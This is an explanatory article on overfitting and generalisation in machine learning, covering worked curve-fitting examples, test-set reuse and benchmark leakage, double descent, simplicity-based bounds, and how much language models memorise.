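# Overfitting and generalisation in machine learning, and why a learned rule can be too complex for people to state

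## What is the difference between generalising and overfitting?

In machine learning, people build programs from examples instead of writing the rules by hand. A trained program generalises when it does well on cases that were not among its examples. It overfits when it has fitted accidents of those examples, such as a faulty measurement or a coincidence, and so does worse on new cases. Statisticians face the same problem when they fit a curve to data. Machine learning also has a related problem, which is that a program can do well on new cases by following a rule that nobody can put into words.

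### How a model learns from examples

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. The straight line y = wx + b has two, w and b. A neural network, which chains together many layers of simple arithmetic, may have billions. Training is the search for parameter values that make the loss small. The loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is; with squared loss, predicting 3 when the answer is 5 gives a loss of 4. For a straight line, algebra gives the best parameters directly. Neural networks are usually trained by stochastic gradient descent, which is described in the review *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026). This method takes a small batch of examples, works out which way to nudge each parameter to reduce the loss on that batch, makes the nudge, and repeats, often going through the whole data set several times.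 The learned rule is the mapping from inputs to outputs that the trained model carries out, whether or not anyone can describe it.

Practitioners split their data into three sets before training. They use the training set to fit the model's parameters. They use the validation set to choose hyperparameters, which are settings that training itself does not determine, such as how many layers a network has or how much each training step changes the parameters. They use the test set only at the end, to estimate how well the finished model will do on new cases.

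Three quantities make the difference between generalising and overfitting exact. In their definitions, h is the learned rule and ℓ(h(x), y) is its loss on an input x whose true answer is y.

- The training error is Ê(h) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ), the average loss over the n training examples.
- The true error E(h) is the loss to expect on a fresh pair (x, y) from the same source as the training data.
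- The generalisation gap is E(h) − Ê(h), the error on new cases minus the error on the training data.

Since E(h) = Ê(h) + [E(h) − Ê(h)], a rule with a low training error and a small gap must have a low true error. Nobody can compute E(h), because that would take every case the source could ever produce, so the average loss on a test set is used as an estimate. The University of Edinburgh's *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models* explains that this estimate is unbiased, meaning it can be too high or too low but is correct on average, provided the test items come from the distribution of interest. The training error is not an unbiased estimate, because training picked the parameters to make it small.

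### Four points and three curves

Suppose the true relation is y = x and a noisy instrument gives four readings: (0, 0.1), (1, 0.8), (2, 2.2) and (3, 2.9). A cubic has four parameters, so exactly one cubic passes through all four points. With rounded coefficients, it is y = 0.1 − 0.117x + 1.05x² − 0.233x³. The least-squares line, which has the smallest total squared error of any line, is y = 0.98x + 0.03. A cruder model, for comparison, is a flat line at the average reading, y = 1.5.

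| Fitted rule | Mean squared error on the four readings | Prediction at x = 0.5 (truth 0.5) | Prediction at x = 4 (truth 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic | 0 | 0.275 | 1.5 |
| Least-squares line | 0.0245 | 0.52 | 3.95 |
| Flat line | 1.225 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

At x = 0.5 the line misses by 0.02 and the cubic by 0.225, even though the cubic has zero training error and would be chosen on that measure alone. The second reading happened to be 0.2 too low and the third 0.2 too high. The cubic overfits because it bends to pass through both, so its shape between the readings is partly due to the instrument's noise. The flat line has the opposite problem, underfitting. It is too simple to follow even the readings it was fitted to, which is already clear from its training error.

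The size of the test also matters. At x = 1.5 the cubic predicts exactly 1.5, the true value, so anyone who tested it only there would have found no error.

Whether a rule overfits depends on where the data came from. A cubic overfits four noisy points from a line, but it can be the best choice for data from a sine wave. Boston University's course notes, *Generalization*, fit polynomials of rising degree to noisy points from a sine wave. The training error falls to zero, while the test error is lowest at degree three. The training data alone are not enough to determine whether a rule overfits, so every learning method has an inductive bias, a preference for some rules over others that fit the data equally well.

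The comparison at x = 4 shows a different problem, because all four readings lie between 0 and 3. A difference in kind between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it is later used on is called a distribution shift. At x = 4 the cubic misses by 2.5, more than ten times its miss at x = 0.5, and testing between 0 and 3 would not have measured that error. The line does well at 4 only because y = x still holds past 3. If the true relation had levelled off there, the line would have failed too, without any overfitting. A good test score measures how well a model does on new cases of the same kind, so relying on it for other kinds requires an assumption about the world.

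### Bias, variance and the usual remedies

Classical statistics explains the trade-off between underfitting and overfitting by imagining that someone repeats the whole exercise many times, with fresh noise each time. For squared loss, the expected error at a given x then splits into three parts:

expected error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the distance between the true value and the average prediction over all those repetitions. Variance measures how much the prediction scatters around that average from one repetition to the next. The noise term is the scatter in the new reading, which no model can remove.

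The cubic's prediction at x = 0.5 is a weighted sum of the four readings, with weights 0.3125, 0.9375, −0.3125 and 0.0625. If each reading has noise of variance σ², the prediction's variance is σ² times the sum of the squared weights, or 1.08σ². The variance is 0.45σ² for the line and 0.25σ² for the flat line. At x = 4 the cubic's weights are −1, 4, −6 and 4, and its variance is 69σ², against 1.5σ² for the line. Neither the cubic nor the line has any bias here, since both can represent y = x exactly. The flat line has little variance but a lot of bias, and its average prediction is off by 1 at x = 0.5 and by 2.5 at x = 4. In the table, the cubic and the flat line give the same wrong answer at x = 4, the cubic because it fits the noise and the flat line because it cannot represent the trend.

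More flexible models usually have less bias and more variance. Plot test error against flexibility and the classical expectation is a U: error falls while the drop in bias dominates, reaches a sweet spot, then climbs as the variance takes over. (Very large neural networks depart from this picture, and as Lavie and colleagues report, their test error can start falling again once they have enough parameters to fit every training example.)

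The standard remedies mostly reduce variance, and the simplest is more data. With a hundred readings at each of the four x values instead of one, the fitted cubic would pass through the average at each value, and its variance would fall by a factor of a hundred everywhere. More data does not reduce bias, though. *Generalization recap* (Gardos, 2026) shows this with a straight line fitted to data from a cubic. The training and validation errors soon meet well above the noise level, and more examples do not lower them.

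Another remedy is a weight penalty. Training then minimises the training error plus λ times the sum of the squared parameters, where λ is a number the practitioner picks. A penalty on the x² and x³ coefficients of the cubic above would shrink them from 1.05 and −0.233 towards zero, and as λ grows the curve flattens towards the least-squares line. With early stopping, the practitioner monitors the validation error as the training error falls and ends training when the validation error stops improving, before the model has had time to fit the finer random details of the training data.

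Cross-validation is a way of choosing between models when there is too little data to set some aside for validation. It leaves out each example in turn, fits the model to the rest, and checks the prediction for the missing example. It works even on the four readings, although three points do not determine a cubic, so a parabola is used here as the flexible model. The parabola through the first three readings predicts 4.3 at x = 3, where the reading was 2.9, while a line fitted to the same three predicts 3.13. Over all four omissions, the mean squared error is 1.09 for the parabola, 0.07 for the line and 2.18 for the flat line. Cross-validation therefore selects the line, without using the fact that the true rule was y = x.

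### How a test set stops being a test

Telling generalising from overfitting relies on test cases that had no influence on the model. Test scores alone can influence it, even if nobody looks at the answers. If a team repeatedly adjusts a model and keeps the changes that raise its test score, after enough rounds it will have selected changes that happen to suit that particular test set.

The computer scientists Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt devised an attack that takes this to its extreme. For example, an attacker submits 1,000 sets of coin-flip answers to a test of 100 yes-or-no questions. About 460 of them will score above 50, with an average near 54. The attacker then submits a final entry that answers each question by majority vote among those 460. This entry will get about 97 questions right, but only about 50 on a fresh set of 100 questions.

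Testing many models on the same test set carries little risk of overfitting to it if the models were fixed in advance. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives a bound for this case: across k models and n test examples, the gap between test score and true performance grows no faster than √(log k / n). Going from a thousand models to a million therefore raises that limit by only about 40 per cent. If each new model depends on earlier scores, the guarantee's dependence on k becomes exponentially worse.

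In ordinary practice, reusing a test set seems to cause much less overfitting than it could in the worst case. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* covers more than a hundred competitions on the platform Kaggle, where entrants could check their progress repeatedly against one hidden set while a second set, used once, decided the final ranking. It found little evidence of substantial overfitting. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) deliberately broke the rule against tuning on the test set. They trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks (standard public tests), drew 30 random hyperparameter settings per search, and compared choosing the winner on the validation set with choosing it on the test set. Choosing on the test set raised the average score by 0.08 to 0.18 percentage points on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs,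 and by roughly 1 to 1.6 points on a much smaller paraphrase-detection task. The top-ranked model stayed the same on all five benchmarks. On CIFAR-10, nearly half the searches had the same winner either way, so using the test set gained nothing in those cases. But random search is a weak way to exploit feedback, as they acknowledge, and a single search involves far less tuning than a whole field does against the same test over years.

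The good record of past benchmarks may also not carry over to newer ones. One explanation for that record is that people respond mainly to clear new best scores, which reveal little about the test set. But many benchmarks now report scores on several tasks at once, so an entry can be best in many ways, as Allouah and Duchi (2026) point out in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*. They attacked four such benchmarks for language models using only restricted feedback. When the feedback was limited to new best overall scores, the attacker came first on the reused test data, but not on held-out data, in 49 per cent of trials on average. This rose to 95 per cent when the feedback gave per-task results for every entry that no earlier entry had beaten on every task. These attacks were deliberate, and the paper leaves open how often ordinary development runs into the same weakness.

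The cruder failure is leakage, where test questions or their answers end up in the training data. Large language models train on text and code from much of the public internet, so any test built from public material is at risk. The best-documented recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024. Developers came to report scores on it for almost every major model. Each task comes from a real bug report or request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, then writes a change, which must pass a set of hidden tests.

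In February 2026 OpenAI withdrew its support for the SWE-bench Verified benchmark in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Its staff had audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six software engineers reviewing each task. They found material flaws in 59.4 per cent of the 138. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution need not share. For example, one test imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In a further 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that the description did not request. The 59.4 per cent figure applies only to these hard tasks, not to all 500 in the benchmark. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the benchmark, which is still well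 above the 5 to 10 per cent error rate that the research group Epoch AI had estimated earlier, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

OpenAI then looked for leakage by having GPT-5 question three models from different companies (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) over 15 turns per task. GPT-5 varied its approach to draw out anything the models had retained. Each model reproduced the original human fix or exact wording from the task description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number, and included the line numbers of the change.

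Flawed tests lower scores and leakage raises them, but the two effects don't simply cancel out, because they interact. If a hidden test requires a name that the task description doesn't mention, a model is very unlikely to pass unless its training data included the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them depends on an unmentioned parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning referred to the software version that introduced it. Scores on the hardest tasks may therefore depend more on exposure to the benchmark than on skill, which is roughly what OpenAI concluded about the recent rise in the best score from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent. How much of that rise is due to leakage is unknown, because the post gives examples of leaked tasks but doesn't say how many there were.

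OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, then audited that too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

### Three separate questions

A high score on a test with plenty of cases, no leakage and no repeated tuning is good evidence that the model does well on new cases of that kind, but much weaker evidence about which rule the model uses. At x = 1.5, the cubic, the least-squares line and the flat line all predict 1.5, so a perfect result at that point could come from any of the three. Similarly, a programming model can pass the same hidden tests whether it works out a repair or recalls the published one.

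Whether a rule generalises is separate from whether people can state it. Here, a rule is statable if a person can write it briefly, in familiar terms, and apply it without running the model. All three curves are statable, since each takes one line of algebra, but the cubic is still wrong by 2.5 at x = 4. A spam filter with a million parameters may sort new mail almost without error even though nobody, including its makers, can say how it decides.

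## Why do networks large enough to memorise their data still generalise?

Large neural networks that classify images often have dozens of parameters for each training example, and engineers routinely train them until they make no training errors. They still classify new images well. Judging by the cubic in the previous section, they should do very badly. The cubic had one parameter for each of its four readings, and it fitted all four exactly but did worse than a straight line on new cases.

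### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues turned this question into a research problem with a simple experiment. They took CIFAR-10, whose training set has 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, and replaced every label with a random one, so a frog might be labelled a truck. They then trained ordinary image networks on these labels, using the same settings as for the true ones. Random labels can't be predicted from the pictures, so the networks could learn nothing from them that would help classify new pictures.

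The networks fitted the random labels anyway. The results below are for training without a weight penalty or any other explicit remedy for overfitting. All three networks also reached 100 per cent training accuracy on the true labels. Guessing scores 10 per cent.

| Network | Parameters per training image | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
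|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 33 | 100% | 9.78% | 85.75% |
| Small Alexnet (convolutional) | 28 | 99.82% | 9.86% | 76.07% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 35 | 100% | 10.48% | 52.39% |

Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on the true ones. The networks could even fit images made of random pixels. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network got 95.2 per cent of the random training labels right without being tuned for the task.

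Memorising a dataset takes relatively few parameters. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels to any n distinct inputs of d numbers each. They project the inputs onto a line where no two coincide. Just before each input they place a hinge, a unit that outputs zero up to that point and rises steadily after it. Each hinge affects only the inputs beyond it, so they can work along the line, choosing each weight to give the next input its label without disturbing the earlier ones. For CIFAR-10, with images cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, this comes to 102,352 weights. The small Inception network has sixteen times as many.

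### What the experiment ruled out

Classical learning theory explains generalisation by the size of the model class, which is the set of all rules the model could implement by varying its parameters. A standard measure of this size is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The VC dimension can differ from the number of parameters. For example, the curves sin(αx) have one parameter but an infinite VC dimension.

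*Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (Lafon and Thomas, 2021) gives a limit on the largest generalisation gap in a class of classifiers. With VC dimension V and n training examples, that gap is on average at most 4√(V ln(n + 1) / n). A linear classifier with ten features has a V of at most 11, so with 50,000 examples the limit is about 0.2. If a network can fit any labelling of 50,000 training images, its V is at least 50,000. The limit is then at least 13, which is useless because error rates never exceed 1.

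The networks' ability to fit random labels is evidence that gradient descent can reach more than a small part of the class, as Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. If training could reach only a small part, the gap between training and test error would have to be small for every labelling, including the random ones. The networks would then have got about 90 per cent of the random training labels wrong, but they got almost none wrong.

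Explicit remedies for overfitting don't account for the result either. With a weight penalty and randomly cropped copies of the training images, the small Inception network scored 89.05 per cent on the test set, only about three points more than without them. On ImageNet the remedies mattered more, raising test accuracy from 59.8 to 77.84 per cent, but 59.8 per cent is still far above the 0.1 per cent that guessing would give.

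The experiment therefore ruled out any explanation based only on the network, its size and the training method, because these stayed fixed while the gap between training and test accuracy went from 14 percentage points to 90. It did not refute the classical theorems, which give conditions that guarantee good generalisation for every possible source of data. A model without that guarantee may still do well on a particular source. The experiment also did not show that networks memorise their photographs when the labels are true.

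### Double descent

The classical U-shaped curve of test error also turned out to be incomplete. Sterkenburg and colleagues credit a 2019 paper by Mikhail Belkin and colleagues with the picture that most later work starts from. As models trained on the same data get larger, test error first follows the U, falling and then rising to a peak near the interpolation threshold, where a model is just large enough to fit every training example. After that it falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. Belkin and colleagues found this pattern, called double descent, in neural networks and in ensembles of decision trees.

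The peak comes from noise, and linear regression has a case with an exact formula for it. Suppose there are n training examples with p features each, all drawn independently from a normal distribution, and that the labels carry noise of variance σ². With fewer features than examples, the noise adds σ²p/(n − p − 1) to the expected test error of the least-squares fit. With more features than examples, infinitely many settings fit exactly. The one with the smallest sum of squared parameters is the minimum-norm fit, and there the noise adds σ²n/(p − n − 1). For 100 examples this gives:

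| Features | 20 | 50 | 90 | 98 | 102 | 110 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error added by noise, in units of σ² | 0.25 | 1.0 | 10 | 98 | 100 | 11 | 1.0 | 0.11 |

With 100 features, exactly one setting of the parameters fits the 100 labels, noise included. Some combinations of features will barely vary across those 100 examples, so matching the noise along them requires enormous parameters. The same combinations vary normally in new cases, where the enormous parameters produce enormous errors. With 1,000 features, many more settings fit the noise, and the one with the smallest parameters overall spreads the noise thinly over many of them.

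This counts only the error from noise. With far more features than examples, a minimum-norm fit also spreads the real pattern across many features and so underestimates it. Whether the total error falls therefore depends on the features. In a favourable case, Lavie and colleagues fit noisy curves with Legendre polynomials, a standard family that gets wigglier as the degree rises. In the usual scaling, higher-degree polynomials are smaller on average, so the one of degree 10 needs a squared coefficient 21 times that of the constant to reach the same average size. A minimum-norm fit therefore uses low degrees where it can and high degrees mainly for the remaining noise. The error depended heavily on the maximum degree below the threshold, but any sufficiently high maximum above it did well.

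The number of parameters in a neural network doesn't reliably locate the peak, because the training procedure also affects where it falls. Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues, whose work Lafon and Thomas summarise, instead used effective model complexity, the largest number of examples on which a given training procedure still brings the training error close to zero. They hypothesised that the peak comes where this number roughly equals n. They trained an 18-layer image network on CIFAR-10 with 15 per cent of the training labels deliberately wrong, and found double descent as they widened the network, as they trained it for longer and as they weakened the weight penalty. The hypothesis is informal and doesn't specify the width of the range around the threshold where test error may rise.

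More data can therefore make a model worse, by moving it towards its threshold. In the linear case with 200 features, noise adds about 1.0σ² to the error with 100 examples and 21σ² with 190.

Later work suggests that double descent is less new and less specific to neural networks than it seemed. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, traces it back to at least 1989. In 2023 Alicia Curth and colleagues argued that, for several methods other than neural networks, the curve becomes U-shaped again when the effective parameters are counted better. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that this argument did not address deep learning.

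### When fitting the noise does little harm

Other rules besides the cubic pass through all four readings of the previous section. One is the least-squares line, y = 0.98x + 0.03, with a very narrow bump added at each reading, just large enough to reach it. The bumps are +0.07, −0.21, +0.21 and −0.07. This rule also has zero training error, but away from the readings it predicts exactly what the line does, so it avoids the cubic's errors there. This is usually called benign overfitting, though some authors prefer "benign interpolation" because "overfitting" already implies harm.

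A minimum-norm fit can arrive at such a rule without anyone designing it. Suppose a linear model has a constant, x, and one bump feature of height s at each reading. To fit a reading exactly, the model must set the parameter on that reading's bump to the line's miss there divided by s. The minimum-norm fit therefore minimises the line's squared parameters plus the sum of its squared misses divided by s². Multiplying this total by s² gives the weight-penalty formula from the previous section, applied to the total squared error, with λ = s². For s = 0.1, the result is y = 0.978x + 0.033 plus bumps. The bumps fit the noise, and the line is the one that the weight penalty would give.

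Data with very many features can provide something close to these bumps, since each training example then has a nearly private combination of weak features. In 2020 Peter Bartlett and colleagues proved when this works in linear regression. Their conditions, as Lavie and colleagues note, concern the effective rank of the features' covariance, which is roughly the number of directions in which the data vary appreciably. In the simplest case the data have k strong directions with variance 1 and D weak ones with a much smaller variance v. The minimum-norm fit then predicts almost as well as possible if:

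- k is much smaller than n, so that the examples pin down the strong directions;
- D is much larger than n, so that the noise spreads over many weak directions;
- the total weak variance, Dv, is much smaller than n, so that the weak directions don't absorb the real pattern as well.

With n = 1,000, k = 10, D = 100,000 and v = 0.0001, noise adds about σ²(k/n + n/D) = 0.02σ² to the error, and the fit shrinks the strong parameters by about 1 per cent.

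If the weak directions together have much more variance than the strong one, fitting the training data exactly can make predictions worse. Ranade and Sahai (2026), in *The Fourth Quadrant*, analyse this with a single training example. Suppose the useful direction has variance 100 and there are 1,000 useless directions with variance 1, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1. By their formulas, the rule that fits the example exactly has a test error of 0.83. The best rule that is a multiple of the training input has a test error of 0.09, but it predicts 10 for a training example whose label is 1, so its training error is 81. The set-up is deliberately artificial and nonlinear methods can avoid the problem, but it shows that good predictions don't always require a low training error, let alone a perfect one.

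Fitting a training set with some wrong labels can make a neural network less accurate without ruining it, which researchers call tempered overfitting. When Zhang and colleagues randomised a share of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted every label, and test error rose steadily with that share until it reached the 90 per cent expected from guessing. The nearest-neighbour rule, a simpler method that copies the label of the most similar training example, behaves the same way. With noisy labels and plenty of data, its error is about twice the lowest achievable.

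### Where a preference for simple rules could come from

Many rules can fit the training data exactly. The leading explanation for why training finds one that also works on new data is an inductive bias towards simple rules. Researchers disagree about where this bias comes from.

In linear regression, gradient descent provably has such a bias. Each update adds multiples of the training inputs to the parameters, so parameters that start at zero remain a combination of those inputs. Only one exact fit has that form. Any other exact fit differs from it by a component at right angles to all the training inputs, which increases the sum of the squared parameters without changing the training predictions. Gradient descent with small enough steps therefore ends at the minimum-norm fit, as Lafon and Thomas prove.

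Such fits can work well on real data. Zhang and colleagues computed one directly for the MNIST handwritten digits, using a kernel method, which amounts to linear regression on a very large set of features. With no regularisation, it misclassified 1.2 per cent of the test digits. But the size of the parameters, measured by their norm, was a poor guide to how well the fit would generalise. Preprocessing the images halved the error to 0.6 per cent but raised the norm from about 220 to 390.

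The same algorithm can also have different biases in models that are built differently. Suppose a model fits the training data whenever 2a + b = 2. Gradient descent from zero ends at a = 0.8 and b = 0.4, the minimum-norm answer. If a and b are each written as a product of two parameters, and all four parameters start at small positive values, gradient descent instead ends close to a = 1 and b = 0. That answer has the smallest sum of absolute values and gives one input no weight. Chou, Maly and Rauhut (2026), in *Compressive Sensing*, review proofs of this tendency towards sparse answers, which have few non-zero parameters, in simplified linear networks. A similar bias in realistic networks is still a conjecture.

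The random-label experiment also gives evidence that architecture affects generalisation. The fully connected network had slightly more parameters than the small Inception network and also fitted the true labels perfectly, but it scored 52 per cent on new pictures, compared with Inception's 86 per cent. Unlike a fully connected network, a convolutional network such as Inception is built to apply the same small filters at every position in an image, so what it learns about a cat on the left carries over to a cat on the right.

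Another possibility is that simple rules take up more room among the possible parameter settings. Suppose a rule requires each of certain parameters to lie within a particular tenth of its range and leaves the others free. One random setting in a thousand will produce a rule that constrains three parameters, but only one in ten billion will produce a rule that constrains ten. According to the volume hypothesis, which applies this idea to training, the great majority of settings that fit the data also generalise well. If that is right, almost any way of finding a setting that fits should find one that generalises.

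### Is gradient descent needed?

Researchers can test the volume hypothesis without gradient descent by drawing parameter settings at random until one fits the training data, a method called guess-and-check. This is practical only for tiny tasks, since matching even 20 yes-or-no labels by random guessing takes about a million tries.

Experiments conflict on whether guess-and-check generalises as well as gradient descent. Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues reported in 2022 that it did about as well. Peleg and Hein then pointed to confounding factors in that comparison, and in their own experiments guess-and-check did worse. The difference was largest for wide networks, and widening a network improved gradient descent but not guess-and-check.

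Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) describe this conflict in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* and look for an answer in a problem simple enough for proofs. The task is to reconstruct a low-rank matrix, a grid of numbers built from a few underlying patterns, from too few measurements to determine it. The model is a product of several matrices, which resembles a neural network with many layers. They prove that guess-and-check gets worse as the model gets wider, until it does no better than a setting drawn at random without using the data. As the model gets deeper, guess-and-check improves towards perfect reconstruction. In their experiments, gradient descent did well throughout.

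So even in a toy problem, gradient descent is sometimes necessary and sometimes not. The theorem on depth is also limited to linear models whose random settings are drawn in a particular way. Nobody has shown which case large modern networks resemble.

The randomness of small batches seems to help only slightly. Wilson cites experiments by Jonas Geiping and colleagues in which gradient descent on the full training set did nearly as well as the usual stochastic version. In a small single-author study, *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Johannsen (2026) found a 1.61-point advantage for small batches over large ones. That gain is useful in practice, but it is tiny compared with the 76-point gap between the small Inception network's score and guessing.

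### A guarantee from description length

There is a precise link between simplicity and generalisation if one measures simplicity by the length of a description. Before seeing the data, fix a code that gives every rule its own string of bits, with no string forming the beginning of another. Let K be the number of bits in a rule's string. For n independent examples and a loss between 0 and 1, the following holds for all the rules at once with probability at least 1 − δ:

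true error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

For one rule chosen in advance, the chance that its true error exceeds its training error by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). The proof allows each rule a failure probability of δ × 2^(−K), which is smaller for rules with longer strings. Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to that allowance and solving for ε gives the square root above. In a code of this kind, the values of 2^(−K) add up to at most 1, so the chance that at least one rule fails is at most δ.

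Wilson takes K to be the Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the rule. Nobody can compute this in general, but the size of a compressed file of the rule, plus a small overhead, is an upper limit on it.

With n = 10⁸ and δ = 0.01, a rule that compresses to a million bits has a true error at most 0.06 above its training error. A million bits is 125 kilobytes, which is short enough for a useful bound but long for a person to read. An uncompressed network with 100 million parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes 1.6 × 10⁹ bits. The extra term is then about 2.4, so the bound is uninformative because the error cannot exceed 1. The bound depends on the compressed size, so adding parameters does not weaken the guarantee if the trained network still compresses well.

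The bound also separates true labels from random ones, which the VC dimension cannot do. To reproduce 50,000 random labels from ten classes, a rule must almost always contain about 166,000 bits of information about them. With n = 50,000, the extra term is then at least 1.07, so the bound correctly gives no guarantee. For a network with millions of parameters trained on the true CIFAR-10 labels, Wilson reports that Sanae Lotfi and colleagues used a refined bound of the same kind in 2022 to prove an error of at most 16.6 per cent, with at least 95 per cent probability.

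The formula needs further changes for language models, because successive words are not independent and the usual loss has no upper limit. According to Wilson, researchers have obtained informative bounds for models with billions of parameters by making these changes. Marc Finzi and colleagues concluded in 2025 that larger language models provably generalise better. Their bounds are consistent with the measured rates at which loss falls as models and data sets grow together.

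Many language models train on more tokens (words or pieces of words) than they have parameters, which helps keep the extra term small. For a hypothetical model with 8 billion parameters that compress to 4 bits each, trained on 10 trillion tokens, the term would be about 0.03 if the simple formula applied. But a bound of this kind covers only how well the model predicts text from the same source as its training data, and doesn't guarantee that its answers are true.

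### Is there still a puzzle?

Wilson argues that none of these phenomena is unique to deep learning and that decades-old theory already covers them. His main example is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that grows with the degree of each term, so that x¹⁰ is penalised more heavily than x². It fits simple data with a simple curve and complicated data with a complicated one, and it can also fit pure noise exactly. He also used a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method older than deep learning, to reproduce the experiment with partly random CIFAR-10 labels. The Gaussian process fitted every label, and its accuracy on new images fell gradually as the share of wrong labels rose.

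Wilson's general recipe is a very flexible model with a mild preference for simple rules, rather than a small model that excludes complicated ones. Zhang and colleagues had written that nobody had yet found "a precise formal measure under which these enormous models are simple". Wilson answers that compressed length is such a measure.

Sterkenburg and colleagues think the newer explanations are still incomplete, because they know of no theorem that connects a property of an individual rule, such as its simplicity, to good generalisation. The newer explanations rely on the simplicity of the rule that training finds, while the classical theorems concern the size of a whole class of rules. Simplicity also depends on how the rule is described, since a change of code can make a long description short.

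For the four readings, the squared parameters of the cubic sum to 1.18, while those of the line with bumps of height 0.1 sum to about 10.8. If a model had both kinds of feature, a preference for small parameters would lead to something close to the cubic, which is the worse rule. The preference helped earlier only because the model could not use x² and x³.

The description-length bound is an argument about the size of a class of rules. At most 2^K rules can have strings of K bits, so if K is small compared with n, it is unlikely that any of them fits the data well by luck. The bound would still hold if someone gave the shortest strings to the most convoluted rules. Because it doesn't really depend on simplicity in the ordinary sense, it isn't the theorem that Sterkenburg and colleagues say is missing, though it resembles it.

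Wilson therefore seems right that old theory can justify confidence in a particular trained network, once someone has measured how far it compresses. It is much less clear that the theory explains why training on photographs or text produces a compressible network. The classical advice to keep the class of rules small only guarded against a rule fitting the data by luck, so it didn't depend on the world being simple. The newer explanation assumes that, among the rules that fit real data exactly, those that are simple by the network's standard tend to be closer to the truth. Wilson cites evidence from Micah Goldblum and colleagues that large networks and natural data both tend towards low Kolmogorov complexity, which would make them a good match. But he also describes it as an open question why larger networks should have the stronger bias towards simplicity.

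## How much of what a model knows is memorised, and how much is a general rule?

A language model that correctly prints all 31 digits of 2¹⁰⁰ may have memorised them from a web page, or it may have learned a general rule for multiplying. Memorising means storing information about a particular training example that doesn't help with others. Because the output is the same in both cases, researchers need a measure that doesn't depend on what the model can recite to tell how much it has memorised and how much it has generalised.

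### Counting memorised bits

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measure memorisation by compression. A model that predicts text well can also shorten it, because a standard technique called arithmetic coding spends about −log₂ p bits on a passage to which the model gives probability p. They compare the trained model with a reference model, which stands in for the process that generated the data. The memorised information in a passage x is the number of bits that the trained model saves beyond what the reference saves:

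memorised bits = log₂ max(p_trained(x), p_reference(x)) − log₂ p_reference(x)

If the reference gives a passage a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰ and the trained model gives it 2⁻¹⁵⁰, the trained model has memorised 50 bits about that passage. If the trained model gives the passage a lower probability than the reference does, the count is zero.

A reference model that can multiply needs very few bits to encode the digits of 2¹⁰⁰, so almost nothing counts as memorised, even if the trained model had copied the digits from a web page. The measure captures how much a model has stored beyond the general pattern, but not how it arrives at a given answer.

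### Filling a model with random data

To measure how much a model can store in total, Morris and colleagues trained GPT-style models on data with no general pattern to learn. The models had roughly 100,000 to 20 million parameters, and the data were sequences of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704 bits. No token helps to predict another, so anything a model learns about the data is memorised.

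The models memorised small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the amount they memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 of the random sequences. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. These figures are lower limits, because gradient descent may not find the most efficient way to store the data.

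At 3.6 bits each, 1.5 billion parameters would hold 5.4 billion bits, or 675 megabytes. This is an extrapolation, since the largest model in the random-data experiment was 75 times smaller. The same paper offers some indirect support for it. The paper uses the capacity figure to predict how well an attacker could tell whether a passage was in a model's training data, and for a model with 1.5 billion parameters those predictions were accurate to within about four percentage points.

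Current models train on far more text than they could store. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, from 2024, trained on 15 trillion tokens. If it can store 3.6 bits per parameter, it has room for only about 0.002 bits per training token. It may have stored some passages in full, but it can have kept almost nothing specific to the average passage.

Morris and colleagues then repeated the experiment with web text, which does have general patterns. The total amount the models memorised rose with the size of the dataset until it neared their capacity. With still more text, it fell, and the models began to predict new text better. Their loss on new text was highest when the dataset size was close to their capacity, which is the double descent described in the previous section. One explanation they offer is that a model without room to store each passage separately has to share information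 between passages, which leads it to learn the general patterns.

The measurement is less certain for text than for random tokens because nobody knows the true process that generates text. The reference was instead a model trained on a larger collection that included the same passages, so anything both models had memorised would count as general knowledge.

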